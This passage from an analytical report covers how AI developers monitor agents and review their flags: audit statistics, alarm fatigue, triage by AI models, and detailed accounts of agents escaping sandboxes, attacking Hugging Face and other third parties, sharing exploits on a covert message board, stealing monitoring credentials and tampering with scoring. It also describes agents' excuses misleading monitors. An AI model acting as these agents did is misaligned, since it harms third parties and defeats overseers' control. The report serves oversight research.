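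The formula assumes that flags arrive independently, so it probably understates real delays. A faulty test environment or a group of agents copying each other can produce dozens of flags at once. If the rate stayed above 12 flags per hour, the backlog would grow without limit, and the developer would have to raise the threshold or leave flags unread.

### Auditing runs that nobody flagged

Reviewers can measure a monitor's precision by checking the runs it flags, but not its recall, because they never see the runs it missed. A monitor that misses half of all misbehaviour can have the same precision as one that misses none. The developer therefore needs to spend some of its audit budget on a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag.

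These audits will usually find nothing, but a clean result still lets the developer estimate an upper limit on the share of bad runs. If a share p of the runs is bad, the chance that n random audits include no bad run is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5 per cent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean audits, the developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the share of bad runs is at most about 3/n.

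This bound falls slowly. A thousand clean audits would take 500 hours at half an hour each, and the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. In a population of 141,006 runs, that is about 420 bad ones, or 70 times the number Anthropic first found. If Anthropic's researchers used 10 of their 50 weekly readings on random runs and found nothing bad for a year, the bound would still be 0.58 per cent. The five models with no bad runs in AISI's exercise had only 44 runs between them, so their joint rate could still be nearly 7 per cent, more than double the rate AISI observed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

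Random audits are therefore a poor way to find rare misbehaviour. Anthropic would have had to audit about 55,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the six bad ones. Random audits are much better at finding common misbehaviour that no monitor was built to detect. AISI had no monitor built for its exercise. Reading 20 of its 122 runs at random would have taken about ten hours and had an 85 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten bad ones.

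The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad run when she reads it. If she recognises only half of them, a thousand audits are only as effective as 500 by a reviewer who recognises them all, and the number of bad runs that could remain rises from 420 to about 840. Even a careful reader can misjudge a run. In July, Anthropic's staff largely took the models at their word when they wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and acknowledged that it should not have based such strong claims on what Claude said it believed.

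If a model behaves differently when it expects people to be watching, a developer who samples only closely watched traffic learns little about the rest. Anthropic has some evidence that observation affects its models. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This result covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5 would act differently when unobserved. It is still a good reason to sample every kind of traffic and keep the selection unpredictable.

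Finally, the bound covers only the runs that the developer sampled from. Auditing more of those runs cannot reveal a bad run in a folder that the developer left out, which is how Anthropic missed its fourth incident.

### Anthropic's search for its own incidents

On 23 July 2026, in response to OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier, Anthropic began reviewing its past hacking tests to see whether Claude had ever reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed.

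The company selected the 141,006 runs in which it believed this could have happened. There were too many for people to read, and Anthropic wanted to quickly disclose anything it found, so it used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search found suspicious transcripts on the first day, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, before it had established what the models had done. By the next day it had identified all three incidents. On 27 July it told the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the exercises, and on 30 July it published its account.

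Nobody noticed anything for about three months after the first of the three incidents, until the search that led to publication a week later. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines had a live internet connection, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

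AISI was faster, although it too relied on general security monitoring rather than anything designed for the exercise. Its agents' misbehaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the security system raised an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI declared an incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. It then reviewed all 122 runs and found nine bad ones in addition to the one the alert had led it to.

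Anthropic's own review missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. They scanned the missed runs and found a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The incident dated from January and brought the total to seven bad runs. Irregular had built all four exercises, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

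The model in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the task impossible. It recognised this and tried to abort, but couldn't because of a fault in Anthropic's software. After failing to reach the target by permitted means, it got onto the internet and broke into a third party's machine, where it collected more credentials, changed system settings and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model had used up its tokens.

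The model tried to give up eight times in all. During a hacking exercise, it is hard for a monitor to judge whether a hacking command is permitted, but a fixed rule could count attempts to quit. Such a rule might have sent this run to a reviewer in January, and each false alarm would probably have revealed a broken test that needed repair anyway.

The fourth incident prompted Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts. These included transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and from training environments and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage passed on only 1.9 per cent of them, but people would have needed 4.6 million hours to read even that share at half an hour each, so Anthropic had Claude do the reading.

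The wider search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test. Even if they were a random sample of everything there was to find, a search that caught only 47 per cent of cases would have a 5 per cent chance of finding all four. The incidents also closely resembled each other, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search, so they were not a random sample. The result also doesn't show how many milder cases the transcripts contain.

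Representative Casar (2026) had asked Anthropic about this kind of gap. He first wrote on 10 August, and the company replied on 24 August. In a second letter, on 2 September, he called the reply insufficient and wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions. He still wanted to know which models, tests and dates the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container.

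Seven days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, so the earlier count of three was incomplete. The September assessment also addressed some of Casar's other requests. It reported the results of the replay experiments, which he had complained were missing from the August reply, and described how Mythos 5 had tried to obtain money for a phone number. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript with the assessment. Outsiders could then examine the most worrying run themselves, but the transcript could not help them judge how many runs the search had missed.

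METR may be better placed to do that. Its agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, gives it access to transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information with it. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is from a separate project on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains.

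Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic's July account partly answers these questions. It states that neither company knew about the open connection, and that both could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Responsibility for the logs matters because auditing them would have taken very little work. In a test environment that is supposed to be offline, harmless runs should make almost no outside connections, so a rule that flags such connections should have a false-positive rate close to zero. Even with one bad run in 23,501, a reviewer would have had time to check every flag.

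## Alarm fatigue and wrongly dismissed flags

A reviewer who has time to open every flag may still dismiss a true one. In 2013 attackers put malware on the network of Target, an American retailer, to steal customers' card data. Target's new detection software caught the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's security team in Minneapolis, which did not act on it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), who describe the case in *99% False Positives*, suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm.

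Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to alarms after many false or unimportant ones. It is easy to confuse with overload, in which flags arrive faster than people can read them and some stay unopened however alert the reviewers are. It also resembles rational discounting, in which people give little attention to a source that is usually wrong. A reviewer who knows that only one flag in 238 is real, and spends two minutes on most of them instead of thirty, may be using her time well. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes how people respond less to an alarm as its false alarms increase, and trust its silence less as it misses more events.

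The difference matters because hiring reviewers relieves overload, while a more precise monitor gives people a reason to stop discounting its flags. Fatigue makes a reviewer handle a flag worse at the end of a shift than she would have at the start, given the same evidence. A developer could test for this by giving reviewers similar trajectories early and late in a shift.

Medical researchers have studied alarm fatigue for years, but *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is no agreed way to measure it and that evidence is lacking on exactly how it grows with the number of alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence either way, because the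 sample was small and the nurses rated themselves.

### What other fields have measured

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients in San Francisco over 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled one of six heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8 per cent of them false, a precision of about 11 per cent.

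That average hides large differences. A single patient with a weak heart signal produced 45 per cent of the alarms that the nurses checked. Alarms for one slow rhythm were false 97 per cent of the time, but alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which can kill within minutes, were false only 32 per cent of the time. A nurse who had learned to discount all heart-rhythm alarms would usually have been wrong about the most dangerous one.

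Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded, so their study shows only the conditions in which fatigue might develop. The evidence they cite for fatigue's effects is a patient's death that the press reported in 2010. The monitor had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing the alarms.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. The 99 per cent in the paper's title is one analyst's estimate. Interviewees explained that most of the alarms counted in such figures were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the organisation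 has a legitimate reason for the activity. For instance, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java, and each outdated version sets off an alarm.

Developers need the same distinction for agents. If the key in the invented case turns out to have been lent to the agent, the monitor correctly detected the use of another team's key but didn't have access to the work ticket that allowed it. If a reviewer records this as a monitor error, someone might make the monitor less sensitive to borrowed keys, when the better fix is to let it read those tickets.

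Alahmadi and colleagues set out partly to explain why security staff in an earlier study did not regard false positives as a significant problem. They recruited their own participants through professional contacts, so neither study establishes how common complaints about false positives are.

Air-traffic control provides better contrary evidence, because researchers could compare alerts with what controllers did. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47 per cent were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones, which suggests that false alerts had not dulled controllers' responses. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

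This suggests that a high rate of false alarms need not do harm when people have their own view of the situation. A controller is already watching the aircraft, whereas a reviewer usually knows nothing about an agent's run until the flag arrives. The alerts were also much more precise than flags on rare misbehaviour would be. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months were false. Their precision was 0.6 per cent, close to the 0.4 per cent of the example monitor on Anthropic's runs, and the reassuring result from 2009 may not hold when precision is that low.

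### Looking for something rare

People miss rare things even without alarm fatigue. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. The researchers proposed that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner.

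Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people who miss a rare target have often seen it but answered too quickly. They had 20 young adults look for tools in images of everyday objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2 per cent of the images contained tools, participants who could not correct their answers missed 31 per cent of the tools. Those who could missed 27 per cent at first but only 10 per cent after corrections, no more than when tools were five times as common.

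That result has limits. Participants took less than three seconds per image on average, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later work in which letting participants correct their responses did not help with harder searches. Researchers have also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

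People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who often sees agents borrow credentials may become good at spotting that but still overlook a kind of sabotage she has never seen.

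Auditing a trajectory should be easier than these tasks because the text stays on the screen, the reviewer may spend half an hour on it, and she can reopen it if she has second thoughts. Quick triage, at a few minutes per flag, is closer to screening luggage. The agent may also keep working while she thinks, so a correction an hour later may do little good.

A trajectory is harder to judge than a suitcase in one respect, because it may contain many pages in which the agent reasons that its actions are permitted. A tired reviewer who expects the flag to be false can use that reasoning as grounds for dismissing it. The laboratory results give good reason to expect misses, but because of this difference they cannot supply a rate for trajectory review. A developer would have to measure how often its own reviewers dismiss correct flags.

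### Dismissed flags at Anthropic

The clearest case of wrongly dismissed flags at an AI developer concerns training environments rather than trajectories. A training environment is an automatically scored task that a model practises on. Some environments have flaws that let a model get the score without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic's automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person then decides whether each flag is right.

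By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairing them. It later disclosed that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for too long.

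Anthropic has not published how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed, or why. Overload probably contributed, because flawed environments were accumulating faster than staff could filter or repair them. Reviewers may also have grown tired or begun to discount flags, or they may have dismissed some to avoid the repair work that confirming them would create.

Wrongly dismissing a flag of this kind can do more damage than dismissing one on a single run, because the model learns from the environment and takes what it learned into later work. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 environments with known flaws. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. The company's production models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The experiment is an extreme case, because ordinary training would mix a few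 flawed environments with many sound ones. But Anthropic suspects that gaps in its quality control may have contributed to the summer's incidents.

Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work with the environments' owners to make its monitors more precise. Both measures are needed, because stricter criteria alone would keep more environments with nothing wrong with them out of training while staff argued over them, and reviewers would still have little reason to believe the next flag.

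### How users answer an agent's requests

Users of coding agents make a similar decision many times a day, when an agent asks permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, which takes work to configure, or by switching the prompts off, which is unsafe in most situations.

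Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of alarm fatigue, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports more informative results from an Anthropic test that used commands known to be dangerous. Human testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the auto-mode classifier stopped 937 (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

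Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of this result, though Hyrax takes it as a precise measurement of approval fatigue. If the testers had blocked 17 per cent throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and still let about 870 through. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may also partly reflect discounting, since people who have just seen dozens of harmless requests have reason to expect another. Anthropic published the comparison when it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result.

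Poor prompts may account for more of the misses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line. A user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains. Claude Code users do refuse when they have something to judge. Hyrax reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

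*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not make the command's effect clear. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A vendor could easily mistake it for trust and remove the approval prompts, which would give the agent more freedom than the user meant to grant. But automatic approval isn't always a sign of neglect. Experienced Claude Code users turn it on more often and also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).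 They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step.

These habits affect any monitor that pauses an agent and leaves the user to decide, as OpenAI's does for long sessions. If the monitor's prompt looks like the fifty requests before it, the user may approve it just as quickly. The prompt should therefore look different and show what the monitor flagged.

### Remedies and their costs

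Grouping duplicate flags is probably the easiest remedy. Treating the San Francisco patient's weak signal as one problem would have removed nearly half of the alarms that the nurses checked. The danger is that a single judgement then covers the whole group. Suppose a faulty test environment sets off the same flag in 40 runs. In 39 of them the agent only touched an outside address by accident, but in one it went on to exploit that address. A reviewer who opens five runs at random has only a one-in-eight chance of seeing the bad one. Software that grouped runs by what the agent did after the flagged action would be more likely to separate the bad run from the rest, but reviewers would have more groups to read.

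Severity tiers save attention only if people keep the top tier small. The San Francisco hospital let 15 per cent of its alarms make a sound, which still left 187 audible alarms per bed per day. One of these was for a heart rhythm that needs no treatment under the guidelines. The manufacturer had set it to show a silent text message, but the hospital had changed it to an audible warning. That alarm accounted for more than a third of the alarms the nurses checked, and it was false 95 per cent of the time. Staff may have to answer for a missed case if they lower an alarm's severity, but they can defend raising it as caution.

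Sorting flags into tiers also creates a bottom tier that busy people stop reading. A flag about an agent that tried and failed to enter a colleague's machine might end up there. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone. Ranking flags by reversibility would help in some cases, such as by putting publishing a package above reading a folder. But it would also rank a failed break-in low, so attempts need a separate rule.

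Requiring a written reason for each dismissal lets reviewers check the decision later, but it may not improve the decision. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their workplace. The employees judged 83 per cent correctly but hardly ever gave a correct justification. Rejecting poorly argued dismissals would therefore have meant rejecting many correct ones.

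Writing explanations also takes time. Adding two minutes to a five-minute triage would cut a reviewer's capacity from 12 flags an hour to fewer than nine, and if ten arrived each hour, the backlog would keep growing. A developer could require full explanations only for severe flags. For the rest, the reviewer could choose a reason from a short list, such as "monitor misread the command" or "permission found", and link to the evidence. Even that would have revealed that the reviewer who dismissed the borrowed-key flag had only assumed that somebody must have allowed the key's use.

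Adding a second reader takes more reviewer time and may catch few extra incidents. Two people who each missed 30 per cent of bad trajectories would both miss only 9 per cent if their errors were independent, but Chen and Howe report earlier findings that when one person misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on double reading as inconclusive. Because reviewers dismiss nearly all flags, requiring two readers for every dismissal would almost halve the number of flags the team could examine. The requirement makes more sense for the most severe flags, and the second reader should not see the first one's verdict.

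### Planted test cases

A developer can also mix known cases of misbehaviour into the reviewers' work and tell them the answer after each decision. Airports do something similar with luggage screeners. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and the screener finds out immediately when a threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

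Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases make people better at finding real ones. They had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 ordinary images, one in ten of which contained it. When the researchers added 50 images with known targets and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. But a further experiment with two kinds of target showed that the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one. Planting cases of credential theft might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice sabotage.

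Chen and Howe compared planting cases with using a second reader, at equal workload. With planted cases, each image had one reader instead of two, and the time saved was spent on extra images that always contained a target. Readers found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and it was unclear whether they had become better at telling targets from non-targets or just more willing to report something. The researchers advised against a clinical trial. However, a false alarm in breast screening can frighten a healthy woman, whereas one about a finished agent run mostly takes up a reviewer's time, so a developer might accept more false alarms in order to catch more misbehaviour.

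The stronger reason to plant cases is to measure how many bad trajectories reviewers miss. If a developer hides 20 among the flags and reviewers catch 14, it learns that they miss roughly 30 per cent of cases like these, which neither precision nor random audits would reveal. This is a lot of work for a small team. Ten planted cases would take up a fifth of 50 weekly readings, and someone has to build realistic trajectories. Reviewers may also come to suspect that a shocking case is a test. Many of OpenAI's moderate alerts already came from staff probing its monitoring, so the suspicion would often be reasonable. Reviewers therefore need to treat every case as real until they have recorded a decision.

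### AI models as the first readers

Developers increasingly let an AI model read flags before people do. The permission-prompt test shows the appeal, since the classifier's block rate stayed flat while the testers' fell. But if the model dismisses a true flag, no person gets a chance to notice it.

This example compares the gain with the risk. Suppose a monitor produces 1,400 flags, six of them true, and a person needs half an hour to review each flag. Suppose too that people miss 30 per cent of true flags in the full pile but only 20 per cent in a shorter list, where true flags are less rare. Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed roughly these proportions at similar levels of rarity when they could not correct themselves. The model's error rates are invented.

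| Arrangement | Flags people read | Reading time | True flags found, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 1,400 | 700 hours | 4.2 |
| People read a random selection | 75 | 38 hours | 0.2 |
| A model passes on 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones | 75 | 38 hours | 4.3 |
| The same, but the model passes on only 50% of true flags | 73 | 36 hours | 2.4 |

With good triage, people find as many true flags as before in about a twentieth of the time. The model has to pass on at least 88 per cent of the true flags to match people who read everything. But few developers could read everything, and even the poor model in the last row is much better than a random selection.

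The averages do not show that a model is more likely than a group of people to repeat the same mistake. Suppose that the six true flags all come from one model that keeps making the same excuse. If human reviewers had an independent 30 per cent chance of missing each flag, they would miss all six less than once in a thousand times. An AI reader that finds the excuse convincing would probably dismiss all six. The studies of double reading suggest that human errors are not fully independent either, but people differ in their assumptions in a way that copies of one model do not.

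Anthropic's offline monitor failed in this way when it accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. An AI triager that read the same reasoning could have dismissed even the few flags the monitor raised. The 89 per cent from the permission test is also weak evidence about such cases, because auto mode would have allowed nearly everything the internal research model did in its July incident.

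Checking a sample of the dismissed flags is a weak safeguard. If people read 50 of the roughly 1,325 flags the model dismissed and found nothing, true flags could still make up nearly 6 per cent of the rest. Planted cases work better for testing a model than for testing people, because a developer can run hundreds of them through the model without taking anyone's time. The developer can also show the model each trajectory with and without the agent's reasoning, to see whether the agent's excuse changes the verdict. But these tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to plant.

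A developer can limit the harm from wrongly dismissed flags by restricting which ones the triage model may close. It might let the model merge duplicates and close minor flags, but send a person every flag at the top severity level and every flag produced by a fixed rule, such as one for an internet connection from an environment that should be offline. The model could rank the remaining flags without closing any. This preserves the evidence, although the lowest-ranked flags would stay unread when there are too many to review. Those flags should be the first to be reconsidered when a responder confirms an incident involving the same monitored model.

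## How OpenAI handled the warnings before and after the Hugging Face breach

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated a true alert, traced it to the right agents and let them continue. The staff understood much of what the agents were doing and judged it tolerable. Alarm fatigue is a poor explanation for that decision, because nobody dismissed the alert as false. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

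Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI published both on 26 August, after investigating itself for a month. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking. The two models involved in the breach were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The research model carried out most of the breach.

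Before the breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. During the incident, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with each other were among those 198.

### What one team saw in late May

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone and offline. But during training in May, some tasks depended on files that the agents could not reach. On 12 May, one agent left a note in the internal service that agents used to install software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also bypassed the restrictions on internet access.

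Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI has not disclosed which team this was, whom the team told, or whether it considered stopping anything. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that OpenAI had known about the internet access since late May, though it would be more exact to say that one team had known. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board.

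The team may have had ordinary reasons for not pursuing the matter. OpenAI constantly deals with models that find shortcuts, and the rules on internet access in this research environment varied by workload, so a forbidden connection might have looked like a configuration mistake. Without knowing how many similar observations staff made that month and how many came to nothing, outsiders cannot judge how much work it would have been to escalate them all.

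The silence probably affected the model that later led the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, built a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. By his account, OpenAI began training the persistent research model on 11 June and gave it access to the same package service, where it could benefit from messages left by earlier models. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during a training run that contributed to this model. Training had reinforced the behaviour. If the team's observation had led someone to close the message board in May, the model would have had less chance to learn from it.

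### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning within its research network. Responders linked the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

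Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. In June the problem was mostly a failure to act, although the responders apparently missed the administrator access that the agents had gained the day before. OpenAI reports finding signs of this access only on 5 July. In the meantime, the agents gained the ability to run their own code on the service. The responders knew about the message board, but this information did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response.

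OpenAI has not published the staff's reasoning. The staff may have treated the alert as a benign trigger, meaning a correct detection of legitimate activity. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, and tracing the alert to ExploitGym ruled out an intruder. But the test permitted the agents to attack only their assigned targets, not OpenAI's network. Their actions would probably have met the NIST, NSA and CISA definition of a control incident.

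Stopping the run would also have had fairly minor drawbacks, because OpenAI could have repeated the evaluation later. The main drawback would have been a delay in testing a model, and some OpenAI executives apparently cared a great deal about avoiding delays.

### A declared incident and a quick restart

Late on 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. This time they found an unauthorised account and other evidence that someone had taken administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

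A rebuilt service was online less than six hours after responders opened the incident. OpenAI blocked the weakness the agents had used and reported it to JFrog, which develops the software, on 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI responded quickly and competently to the compromised server, but it did not address why a model had compromised it or how so many agents had come to use the same methods. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board, which the rebuild erased only as a side effect. In early July, OpenAI repaired only the security problem. It later concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

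The repair held for about two days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The research model's agents had trained while the old board existed, so they presumably needed little prompting to look for a replacement. OpenAI had defined the incident it declared on 5 July too narrowly, and it resumed the evaluations without the monitors that might have revealed what the agents did next.

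### Hugging Face's disclosure

OpenAI describes no alert during the breach. On 9 July its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent found another way out, and OpenAI mentions no review of the blocked attempt. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined this period for OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

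On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. (Willison's timeline puts this contact on 16 July.)

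This was a missed opportunity, although it is easier to see in hindsight. The people who made the enquiry thought OpenAI might be a victim. Other staff knew that OpenAI's agents had recently evaded their internet restrictions, and ExploitGym was still running. Anyone who put these facts together would have had reason to check OpenAI's own logs. OpenAI does not report that anyone checked them until a different alert led responders there two days later.

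### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package service at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The technical report includes a timeline of what the agents did between those times.

| Time (UTC) | Time since the alert | Event |
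|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents take full control of a machine outside their container |
| 16:35 | 4 h 32 min | Agents start a privileged workload and soon gain access to a copy of a machine's disk |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account on the package service |
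| 16:50 to 17:00 | 4 h 47 min to 4 h 57 min | Agents take over parts of the live evaluation system |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | Agents solve an assigned ExploitGym task |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the runs |
| 00:55 on 20 July | 12 h 52 min | Responders delete the administrator account |

The sensor credentials are especially worrying because OpenAI uses the sensors to detect intrusions. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials, but it says agents used others to create connections that may have exposed a limited part of its internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data.

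A faster response would not have prevented everything that agents did to OpenAI's systems. Agents had been attacking these systems since 9 July and had stolen a key for creating administrator credentials on 13 July. In a separate run on 19 July, another unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in. Responders therefore had to remove what past agents had left as well as stop the agents still running.

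Responders also could not tell from the alert which agents to stop, and only later connected it to ExploitGym. To stop the activity within the first half hour, they would have had to pause every workload that could plausibly have caused it. OpenAI is now developing tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task, which would make such a broad pause easier.

### How OpenAI linked the two investigations

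On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own breach. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. The two companies had probably been investigating the same attack.

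Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it ended. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report and gives a delay of roughly ten days, counted from the start of the attack. The figures differ mainly because of these different starting points.

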